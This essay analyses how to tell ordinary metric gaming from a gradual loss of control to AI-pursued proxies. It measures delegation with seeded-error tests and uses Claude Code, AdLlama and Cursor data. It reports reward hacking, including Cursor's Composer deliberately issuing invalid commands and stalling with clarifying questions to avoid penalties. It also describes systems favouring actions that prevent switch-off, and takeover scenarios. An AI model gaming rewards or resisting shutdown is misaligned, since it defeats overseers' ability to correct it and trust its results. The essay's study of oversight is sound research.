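# Signs that would confirm or weaken AI-driven proxy displacement

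## Two explanations of a metric going wrong, and what each predicts

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police departments use reported crimes as a proxy for safety, and companies use profit as a proxy for value to their customers. Once people gain by raising the number, some of them find ways to raise it that do nothing for the goal behind it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who studied it in macroeconomic indicators. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who works on the subject, describes a well-documented case in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). The French colonial government in Hanoi paid citizens for every rat tail they delivered. Soon there were rats without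 tails running through the city, presumably free to breed and supply more tails, and some residents had set up rat farms.

The same thing can happen with AI. An outcome-trained agent is an AI system that takes actions and is trained on measured results, such as sales, customer retention or closed support tickets. Its optimized metric is the number its developers train or select it to raise, which is also a proxy. When that number goes up and the benefit does not, there are two possible explanations.

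The first explanation is ordinary metric gaming, which means raising a metric without the benefit it stands for, in a way that the institution can still notice and repair. The second treats the failure as an early stage of something worse, a gradual loss of control that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2019. The end state of that process has no established name, so we call it proxy displacement. In that state, a proxy pursued by AI systems has replaced the original goal in practice, and people can no longer restore that goal. This inability to restore the goal is the main difference from gaming. A company whose support agent closes tickets without solving anyone's problem has a gaming problem, which becomes displacement only if nobody can any longer make that agent, or its successor, solve customers' problems.

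### Christiano's story, step by step

The story comes from "You get what you measure", Part I of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes a gradual failure that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Part II describes AI systems that do seek influence, and it ends in sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

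Trial and error works only for some goals, whether or not AI is involved. Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many messages and keep the ones that work, without understanding why they work. Now suppose you want to help Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. You can't tell whether you succeeded by counting votes, so trial and error doesn't work. Christiano lists other pairs of the same kind: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources.

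Machine learning widens the difference, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) claims that machine learning helps more with easily measured goals than with hard-to-measure ones. It may well help with both. The explanation requires only that it helps less with hard-to-measure goals, and that institutions, which already lean towards what they can count, adopt it where it works.

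People then set AI systems to pursue proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies and the goals diverge. Police forces that optimize for fewer complaints end up suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Companies that optimize for profit end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People notice, and Christiano writes that for a while they cope by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against abuse. This stage matters when looking for evidence, because it includes the successful repairs that a sceptic would point to.

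The situation changes when the system grows so complex that people can no longer work out the right patch by reasoning directly. They then hand that job to trial and error as well. Trial and error needs a score, and that score is another proxy. For example, if a regulator lets a model tune its rules to minimize detected violations, fewer detections may mean fewer violations or better hiding. The original problem then recurs in the process meant to fix it, perhaps on a longer timescale, and without the human judgement that used to be outside the loop.

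Finally, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals hinders large attempts at repair, even without a plot. For example, if switching off an automated policing system would lower the public's reported sense of security, actions that keep the system running score better on its metric than actions that let people switch it off. Clarke found the essay unclear on why such a condition should last and proposed five mechanisms that could make it permanent, from short-term incentives to this kind of opposition.

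In the future Christiano describes, there is no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer in absolute terms for a while, even as they lose the ability to steer society. Reform movements arise but are poorly directed, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano did not present this as the most likely future, and in the comments under the essay he said that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

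### Dantzig's diet

The mathematician George Dantzig's attempt to diet by computer is an example of ordinary gaming in which almost everything went wrong but nobody was harmed. Dantzig devised the simplex method, a practical procedure for linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under a set of constraints. He recalls in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that his doctor advised him to lose weight in the early 1950s, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals.

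He wanted to eat less without feeling hungry. Fullness has no unit, so he needed a proxy, and he chose the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. With data on over 500 foods, the program looked for the amounts that made

total fullness = sum over foods of (weight per unit − water per unit) × amount

as large as possible, while keeping the diet under 1,500 calories a day and meeting the nutritional requirements.

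The first menu was odd but plausible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so his formula counted all of it towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The program then produced a menu with two pounds of bran a day and, after he capped bran, one with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which had much the same nutritional profile. At that point his wife, Anne, who had been reading the menus and liked some of the ideas in them, put him on a diet she devised herself, and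 he lost 22 pounds.

Nobody meant to game the metric here. The program optimized exactly what Dantzig had specified. The problem was also about as easy to correct as gaming gets. He caught each error within roughly a day by relying on his own taste and his wife's judgement, neither of which the program could influence, and he had full authority to change the model. His colleague Ray Fulkerson joked that he was crazy to try it, because people solve such models to make schedules for others to follow. Dantzig both set the metric and had to consume the result, whereas most institutions separate those roles.

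The errors became more plausible as the patches accumulated. The 500 gallons of vinegar were an obvious mistake, but a determined dieter might actually try eating two pounds of bran a day. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) draws a similar lesson for computers and AI, that results less vivid than Dantzig's can still be deeply flawed in ways that are not obvious. Four menus in an anecdote that Dantzig told for laughs some forty years later do not establish a trend, but they illustrate how patching can remove the most obvious errors and leave the rest.

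### Five predictions

The two explanations make different predictions about how much people delegate, how the gap between the metric and the benefit changes, how long correction takes, what happens after a repair, and how much people lose by withdrawing the system.

Dantzig delegated one supper at a time, and Anne could check the computer's output before it became a meal. Under ordinary gaming, people delegate more where a system performs well and less when a failure comes to light. Christiano's account predicts that delegation will keep rising despite known failures, because anyone who holds back loses ground to a rival who does not. Much therefore depends on competition, and there is disagreement about whether it limits the problem or makes it worse. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza counts competitive markets among the limits on proxy failure, because a firm whose internal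 indicators lead it to make unusable products will not survive, and its managers know it. But he also points out that profit and consumption are themselves only proxies for welfare. If both points hold, competition should narrow the gap between proxy and goal where it costs the deploying firm money, and leave it alone or even widen it where it earns the firm money. For example, a support agent that closes tickets without solving anything drives customers away, while a sales agent that talks people into purchases they later regret may not, at least for some time.

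Both explanations predict that a gap between the metric and the intended benefit will tend to open as optimization pressure rises, so a gap alone doesn't show which is right. Optimization pressure is the amount of training, search or selection that developers apply to a metric. Braganza and his co-authors argue that any use of a proxy creates a push away from the goal, though not always one strong enough to make the measure useless. The explanations differ in what happens after people revise the metric. If the gaming is ordinary, the benefit catches up again. If the gradual-failure explanation is right, each revision helps less than the one before, and the gap reopens in places where fewer people are measuring. Seeing any of this requires an independent measure that tracks the intended benefit, is not used in the agent's training, and is hard for the agent to influence.

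Correction time runs from the start of gaming to its reversal. Ordinary gaming predicts that it stays level or falls as institutions learn. The gradual-failure story predicts that it grows, because the systems become harder to understand and fixing them comes to depend on other systems. Correction time is not enough on its own, because worsening control can increase the number of active exploits (ways of raising the metric without the benefit) before it lengthens the typical correction. If new exploits appear at a rate of r per month and each survives for c months, then on average r × c are active at any time. Dantzig faced about one new exploit a day and removed each within about a day, so he never had much more than one active at a time. An institution that meets two new exploits a month and takes three months to correct each has about six active. If automation raises the rate to twenty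 a month and corrections still take three months, it has about sixty.

Whether c rises depends partly on how interpretable the systems are. Clarke argued that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught because human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, and that machine-learning systems make tampering harder to catch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such systems are far more interpretable than individual humans. He thought the worry applies when one system replaces a whole institution, but that the period in which people could still prevent failure looks more like AI replacing individual workers. Clarke agreed with much of this. Another commenter doubted that AI systems are more interpretable even than single workers, arguing that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page than to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed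 a post to a user.

AI can also help with the repairs. One commenter on Christiano's essay expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default, reasoning that people would use AI systems to improve human reasoning. That would shorten correction times, but whether the effect lasts depends on the fourth step of the story. An AI assistant can make repair easier by helping an auditor understand a system, but if its developers trained it to produce audits that auditors approve of, the audit becomes subject to the proxy problem too.

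Recurring exploits are weak evidence of gradual failure by themselves. Dantzig's program produced a new exploit after every patch, and Braganza describes the same dynamic across biological and social systems as a "proxy treadmill". People add a second measure to protect what the first one neglects, then a third, and the system becomes more complicated and expensive to run. Though tiring, this can continue indefinitely. The gradual-failure story makes the stronger prediction that later exploits are harder to see than earlier ones, and that a metric eventually guides the patching itself.

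Finally, Dantzig could stop using the system at any time. He lost nothing by doing so, because Anne could plan a diet without a computer, and that fallback worked better. A fallback like this survives ordinary gaming, but under the gradual-failure explanation it weakens as people lose the skills, the institution comes to depend on the system, and rivals that keep their systems gain an advantage.

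| Quantity | Ordinary metric gaming | Gradual-failure story | What both allow early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions left to AI without an effective human check | Rise where systems perform, fall after failures come to light | Keep rising through known failures | A rise |
| Gap between metric and benefit as optimization pressure rises | Widens, then narrows after people revise the metric | Narrows less with each revision, reopens where fewer people measure | A widening gap |
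| Correction time | Level or falling, with a small backlog | Growing, or level with a growing backlog | Quick repairs |
| Recurrence after repair | New exploits, but rarer or less harmful | New exploits that are harder to see; repair comes to run on a metric | New exploits after each patch |
| Cost of withdrawing the system | Modest, because a fallback survives | Climbs until nobody with the authority to withdraw it will pay | A low cost |

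### Why early repairs and good numbers settle little

The last column of the table is the main difficulty. Suppose a company finds its sales agent misleading customers and fixes it within a week. Ordinary gaming predicts this, but so does Christiano for the early period, so the observation's likelihood ratio (how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other) is close to one. A hundred such repairs, taken one at a time, would not distinguish the two explanations much better.

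Good headline figures are even less informative. Clarke notes that reported security, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP should all look excellent in a world that is losing control to proxies, because the systems pursue those numbers. Christiano makes the same point about states, since appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals. Clarke adds that the arguments become lopsided, because people who think things are going well can cite figures, while people who think otherwise may have only a vague sense of loss. Police statistics already show the problem on a small scale. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its numbers affect officers' promotion and pay. In one year in New York City, according to Clarke, reported crime was down 80 percent, and the discrepancy emerged only when officers, in interviews, put the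 real fall at about 40 percent.

The good numbers might even be accurate. People who accept the gradual-failure story disagree about what life in such a world would be like. One participant in the 2019 debate imagined that everyone alive at that point would lead a great life and lack only influence over the future, but reported that none of half a dozen people interested in AI safety shared this impression. Clarke's list of possibilities ranges from slow human extinction to a world better than the present one. If the better versions are right, even an accurate survey of well-being would not detect the loss of influence.

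The rival explanation, ordinary gaming, is also hard to disprove, like Christiano's. By definition, an institution can repair ordinary gaming, so a defender can always say that an unrepaired case will be repaired later. Braganza gives an example from science. Researchers have known and complained since the 1960s that samples in some disciplines are too small to give accurate results, yet the problem has persisted for some sixty years with no AI involved, apparently because academic careers depend on publication counts. A long correction time in an AI system therefore means little until someone compares it with how long the same institution took to correct comparable failures before.

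Trends distinguish the two explanations better than single cases do, because each explanation predicts a direction, while one quick repair fits either. If later repairs are as quick as earlier ones even though optimization pressure and delegation have both risen, that is hard to reconcile with the gradual-failure explanation. Ordinary gaming is hard to reconcile with later repairs that take longer, hold for shorter periods and leave more exploits active. The trend has to be measured while pressure is rising, because a flat trend doesn't test either explanation if neither delegation nor optimization increased during the period.

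Trends take time to detect, but Christiano said in the comments that the decisive period "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, because he expects the most capable systems to arrive close to a very rapid acceleration of technology. He mentioned something like a year between things going off the rails and an outright robot takeover, which would leave one or two points of annual data. Another commenter thought that intermediate states would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximizing manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo them would soon lose nearly everything else. If either is right, measurements have to be frequent and start well before the trouble does.

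### Objections from 2019

The best-organized early objections are in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) by Grue_Slinky, a user of the forum LessWrong. Grue_Slinky raised three objections and said none of them was decisive.

The first is historical precedent, such as Dantzig's diet. People who acquire a powerful new method apply it to everything they can, quickly notice where it fails to solve their real problem, and stop using it there. Since 1950, people seem to have used computers for the problems they wanted to solve and to have gone on valuing things computers couldn't quantify, such as love, honor and justice, though somebody at the time might have worried that algorithms would make us forget them. It is unclear why machine learning should be different.

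A reply in the comments was that the story applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy. The commenter imagined more than 90 percent, which has no real historical precedent. Clarke adopts a similar assumption, saying that the essay never states it but does describe AI running corporations, law enforcement and legislation. The reply is effective against the precedent of Dantzig's vinegar, in which one man consulted a machine about supper and had a wife and a doctor to turn to. That case tells us little about a world in which machines also advise the wife and the doctor. But if nothing short of 90 percent counts, no observation made today could count for or against the story. A defender who wants to cite evidence has to accept that the slopes at lower shares are informative, whether they support the story or weaken it.

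The second objection is that the process should become visible gradually, well before AI matches human abilities in general. Companies had already deployed a great deal of machine learning by 2019, but the critic saw no particular sign of the process. The reply was that although AI's economic impact was still very minor, the concerns about bias in AI systems were an early sign, since nobody can measure the fairness of a classifier.

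This is the weakest of the replies. Shah raised the problem when Clarke used a similar example, the predictive algorithms of US police departments. If people had to choose between lower crime and costs with algorithmic bias, and higher crime and costs with only human bias, it is not clear that they would choose the second on reflection. A system can pursue a crude metric and still do better than the people it replaced. Journalists and researchers also found the bias and made it a public issue, as one would expect with ordinary gaming. The other half of the reply rests on AI's small role in the economy, so it has weakened as that role has grown. An absence of signs would mean more in 2026 than it did in 2019.

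The third objection is that there is no clear reason to single out measurability, since deep learning has other weaknesses. It does badly where data are scarce, and a country's GDP gives a few hundred data points at most, so one might predict that microeconomics will advance much faster than macroeconomics and write an alarming story about that. The commenter replied that deep learning will probably overcome its other weaknesses in time, while the difficulty of getting it to do what people mean, as opposed to what they measure, seemed most likely to remain. This reply has some merit, because more data and more capable models can cure a shortage of examples but do not by themselves supply a target for a goal that nobody knows how to score. The commenter also admitted that models might come to do what people mean. If they do, machine learning will stop favouring measurable goals, and the second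 step of the proxy displacement story will no longer hold.

Economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019) disputes the size of the effect. It treats AI systems as agents in the economist's sense, meaning parties paid to assist someone. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra returns they get because their employer cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that the employer's losses to these rents grow in proportion to activity, so that someone who does twice as much through agents loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Christiano's argument requires the losses to grow faster than the gains until people are worse off. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old king is not obviously worse off with cleverer advisers, and he knows of nothing in the very large literature on agency to support Christiano's claim. Models in that literature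 typically assume perfectly rational agents and find modest losses.

Christiano answered in the comments on Overcoming Bias that the child king is worse off when the king next door gets cleverer advisers, because competition then forces him to defer more and more on matters too complex for him to follow. He added that the standard models assume both the employer and the agent are perfectly rational, and that once the employer has limits, the costs should resemble those of hidden information. Hanson replied that some models do pair a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent and show no huge added rents, and he asked for a concrete model that shows them. Others objected that the literature takes enforceable contracts and working institutions for granted. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a follow-up post written with the researcher Tom Davidson, examined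 Hanson's argument in more detail. Economists' models rarely consider agents more intelligent than the people who employ them, so neither side can rely on them much.

Hanson provides a sensible default. If losses only keep pace with gains, the fraction of each gain lost to gaming should stay roughly constant as systems become more capable. A rising fraction would be evidence for Christiano, and since his claim is the more dramatic one, it seems right that he should have to show the rise.

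### The objection from society

A more recent objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), is that gradual scenarios ignore how technology is embedded in society. He examines two accounts from 2025: Kasirzadeh's, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses, and Kulveit and colleagues', in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state slowly erodes. He says both include feedback that reinforces the danger but leave out the feedback that would slow it, which comes from people interpreting what is happening to them, organizing and fighting back. His precedents include the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in strikes and union bargaining over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to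 take different paths because their institutions differ, whereas the scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout.

Christiano is not one of Jedlička's two targets, and the objection only partly applies to him. Christiano's 2019 essay already describes resistance by populist movements that aim badly and by states that slow down and fall behind. His account would therefore be weakened by evidence that resistance to AI succeeds, but not by evidence that people object to it. Resistance can have an effect without repairing the metric. Jedlička himself describes the direct impact of the machine-breakers as often short-lived. A strike that keeps an AI system out of a workplace for a year changes who does the work, but it may do nothing to bring the metric back into line with the goal.

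Some of his mechanisms also support the gradual-failure story. He expects path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who defend its expansion. Both would make a system harder to withdraw. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, since nothing guarantees that they will do so again. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before sudden unrest interrupts them, so years of rising delegation without much protest would not refute him.

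His point about differing institutions is more useful for testing, because an uneven rollout would let us compare societies that hold back with those that don't. Christiano's account implies that a state which restricts outcome-trained agents will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and that this will discourage others from doing the same. If a state withdrew such systems from an area such as policing or benefits administration and suffered no lasting disadvantage, that would count against a step his account depends on.

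## Measuring how many decisions are left to outcome-trained agents

Christiano's story is about institutions that hand over far more decisions than Dantzig did and check far fewer of them. Testing it means measuring an institution's effective delegation share, which is the share of its decisions that AI makes without a human check that would catch an error. Here we count only decisions made by outcome-trained agents, because the story depends on systems that pursue a measured result.

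### Counting the decisions

This measure counts decisions, meaning choices that change something outside the AI system, such as refusing a claim or emailing a customer. Hours of use and numbers of licences are easier to collect, but they are weak evidence of who decides. The measure weights each decision by what is at stake, such as the money involved or how hard the result is to undo, so that refusing to pay for an operation counts for more than a $20 refund.

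An analyst starts from all the institution's decisions and counts those AI makes, including recommendations that take effect once a person approves them. She then keeps only the ones from systems that developers trained on real results, which usually means asking the developer what the training rewarded. A model that learned to write letters by copying good letters can still make mistakes, but no score pulls its mistakes in a particular direction. Finally, she discounts human review that doesn't work, using the catch rate, which is the fraction of bad decisions that reviewers stop:

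effective delegation share = (unreviewed AI decisions + reviewed AI decisions × (1 − catch rate)) ÷ all decisions

Suppose an insurer trains a claims-support agent on the number of tickets it closes. The company makes 100,000 decisions a month, and for now we assume they matter equally. Staff make 40,000 and the agent makes 60,000, of which 45,000 take effect unreviewed and 15,000 go to a human reviewer first. The insurer might report that it has delegated 45% of its decisions, since a person makes or signs off on the rest. But when an auditor plants errors among the cases under review, the reviewers catch only 30% of them. At that rate, review would miss an error in 70% of the reviewed decisions, or 10,500 a month, so these count as delegated too. The effective delegation share is therefore (45,000 + 10,500) ÷ 100,000, or 55.5%.

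Weighting by stakes can change the result a lot. Suppose the unreviewed decisions are mostly address changes and small refunds that carry 10% of the money at stake, while the reviewed ones carry 30% and the staff's own decisions carry 60%. The share weighted by money is then 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 31%. Companies have good reason to automate low-stakes decisions first, so the weighted figure will often start out lower than the plain one. The weighted figure is also more important to watch, because it would rise if the insurer let its agent move on from address changes to refusing claims, even if the number of automated decisions stayed the same.

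### Testing whether review works

The catch rate comes from a seeded-error test. An auditor writes decisions that a competent reviewer with enough time should reject, asks independent experts to confirm that they are wrong, and adds them to the normal queue. The auditor records how many the reviewers reject and blocks any they approve from taking effect. The auditor must also record how many sound decisions the same reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects 30% of cases at random will catch about 30% of the planted errors without reading anything.

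The insurer's test doesn't need to be very large. If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 24% and 36%, which puts the effective delegation share between roughly 54.5% and 56.5%. A precise estimate of the catch rate would matter more if reviewers checked most of the agent's decisions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real test of this kind. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before acting. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but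 only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own project is at risk, and they may have paid less attention. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to support replacing the permission prompts with an automated check. Still, the artificial setting was the same throughout, so it is hard to explain the fall from 17% to 5% by the setting alone.

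Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. This may not reflect careless review, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do exercise judgement when a question is worth their time. The choice to count commands or plans therefore affects how much control people appear to keep. A developer who rewrites a plan and then approves two hundred commands without checking them has kept a good deal of control, but a count of commands would miss it.

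Planted errors also help to interpret a simpler statistic, the rate at which people override an AI's recommendations. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the policy institute RAND suggests tracking this rate, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks a system's authority covers. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Planted errors can distinguish the two because the auditor controls their quality. If the AI has improved, reviewers will override fewer real decisions but catch planted errors at the same rate. If they have stopped looking, the catch rate will fall too.

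Choosing which errors to plant is harder. For the insurer, an obvious error would be paying someone who has no policy. A subtler one would be a polite, accurate reply that closes the ticket but leaves the customer without the money they are owed. An auditor who plants only obvious errors will get a reassuring catch rate that reveals little about whether proxy failures get caught. Planting both kinds every few months would also test the prediction that later exploits are harder to see than earlier ones, as long as experts keep the planted cases comparably difficult over time.

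*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, recommends this sort of test for exposing reviewers who rubber-stamp AI decisions. In a useful comment on the post, one reader argued that planted cases would catch many failures of oversight, but mostly the expected ones that are easy to write down. They would also miss failures of the institution around the reviewer. Staff may be unwilling to act on a problem because of liability, or may identify it correctly but respond too slowly. A catch rate is therefore closer to a ceiling on how much control review provides. If the insurer's reviewers flag 30% of bad decisions but their managers act on half of those, the effective catch rate is 15% and the delegation share is 57.75%.

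### What usage data can fill in

No institution appears to publish an effective delegation share, but a fair amount of data exists on some of its components. Much of the most detailed data comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its models.

The clearest evidence on human checks is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without approving any individual action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

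That is plausible, and it would mean that the 40% figure overstates how much control people have given up. But an interruption shows only that a user noticed something, and we don't know how many problems users missed. A fair comparison would require planting an error in the middle of a run and recording whether the user stops it. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked handing work to an agent may have quit long before their 750th session. It therefore can't show that any given user, let alone any institution, delegates more over time.

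Two other figures do track change over time. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. This pattern would be expected if people delegate more where systems perform well. Outside the company, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

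The autonomy study also examined 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. This is an upper bound, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on harder work, appearing in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

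What the 73% means depends heavily on the catch rate. If every human in the loop would catch an error, AI would act without an effective check in 27% of calls. If they caught errors only as often as the paid testers did, the figure would be about 90% (27% + 0.864 × 73%). Neither figure is an estimate, because a human in the loop may give instructions without ever seeing a permission prompt. Both are also shares of AI actions, whereas the effective delegation share includes decisions people make themselves, which lowers it. Weighting by stakes would lower it further, because only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

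The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work. It classes a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and as augmentation when the two work on it together. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation increased slightly between November 2025 and February 2026 in both its chat product and its API traffic, and also reported a sharp decrease in API automation. Yet coding agents were spreading quickly. Anthropic reports elsewhere that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

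These findings can all be true, because the automation figure depends on the mix of products. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and it splits a job into many small calls that the Index labels as separate tasks. The effect of experience also varies by product. People who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, the opposite of the pattern in Claude Code. A reported rise or fall in automation is therefore weak evidence that people are delegating more or less.

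Product design seems to affect how much people delegate. In a later edition with data from spring 2026, Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, another of its tools. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A blog post, for example, typically took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both ran on the same class of model, Sonnet. An institution's delegation share could therefore jump because a vendor redesigned an interface, without any change in competition or capability.

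None of these figures shows whether anyone trained the deployed system on outcomes. A business that uses Claude to answer customers looks the same in the Index whether it selected its system by how many tickets it closed or by no particular measure. The Index found that sales outreach and automated trading had at least doubled their shares of API traffic in three months. Outcome training would be easy in both fields because they produce plenty of measurable results, but that doesn't show that anyone did it. Anthropic also can't see the decisions people make without Claude, so it can't calculate what share of all decisions is left to agents. Surveys of companies are even less informative. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and a firm with one chatbot counts the same as a firm that automates every claim.

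### Systems known to train on outcomes

Researchers can identify outcome-trained agents only when developers have described the training. The best-documented case is AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. An advertiser types a line, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser selects up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows people the versions that perform best.

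The first model behind this feature, released in November 2023, learned to imitate a curated set of ads. For AdLlama, the researchers collected past ads that were identical except for their text and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write text that the reward model scored highly. They added a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write too much. In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those who received AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher and created 18.5% more ad variations than those who received an improved imitation model.

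Meta trained the model on click-through, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote is a proxy for purchases. They didn't use purchases because they are too rare to give a clear signal. Purchases are in turn only a rough guide to whether the ads served the people who saw them, and experiments have found harms when developers optimize models for audiences. The trial results don't address this, but they do show why adoption data can't identify outcome training. Both groups of advertisers used the same feature on the same screen, so a survey of AI use would have recorded no difference between them.

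It is less clear how much the advertisers delegated. They could use the suggestions, edit them or write their own, so every AI-written line that ran had passed a human check. Nobody planted a misleading ad among the suggestions to see whether advertisers would reject it. Jiang and colleagues take the extra variations as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied with the model. The variations could also mean that advertisers relied on it more, and in practice satisfaction and reliance might be the same thing.

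Coding assistants train on outcomes much more frequently. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, explains how the coding company Cursor trains a model that suggests a developer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

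0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making suggestions only when it expects the user to accept at least a quarter of the time. Cursor releases new versions to users throughout the day, and each round of release and data collection takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Measuring delegation by acceptance rate would show a large increase when there was hardly any. Users may well have benefited from fewer interruptions.

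By March 2026, Cursor had extended the method from suggestions to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. In a trial, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also found ways to exploit its reward. The training process originally discarded attempts in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

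The other exploit matters more for measuring delegation. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The engineers noticed the rate of edits changing and altered the reward. Otherwise, an outside observer might have seen the agent consulting people more often and concluded that delegation was falling. Anthropic treats Claude's requests for clarification as an important kind of oversight, and often they probably are. But when a metric affects how often an agent asks questions, those questions aren't evidence of human control until someone checks how the answers change what the agent does.

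Not every system trained with reinforcement learning counts as outcome-trained here. GitHub used reinforcement learning to refine a similar suggestion feature in Copilot, with rewards from a grader its developers designed to score suggestions on code samples. Those scores are also a proxy, but they don't come from what users did with the product. In 2025, Cursor's engineers called their own approach unusual because most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples. Outcome-trained systems may therefore make only a small share of AI decisions today. The public cases are in advertising and software, where results arrive within hours. None are in policing, benefits or insurance, the kinds of institution most important to Christiano's story, though a company that trained a claims agent on closed tickets would have little reason to announce it.

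### Who could still decide otherwise

The delegation share describes who makes decisions, but people may keep the final say over decisions they rarely make. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

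To see how these measures work, suppose five people at the insurer set claims policy by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The table compares this committee with versions of it changed in each of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think AI can reduce human agency: removing people from the decision, giving AI systems a part in it, and letting AI systems control the agenda.

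| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of minimal coalitions | All-human minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
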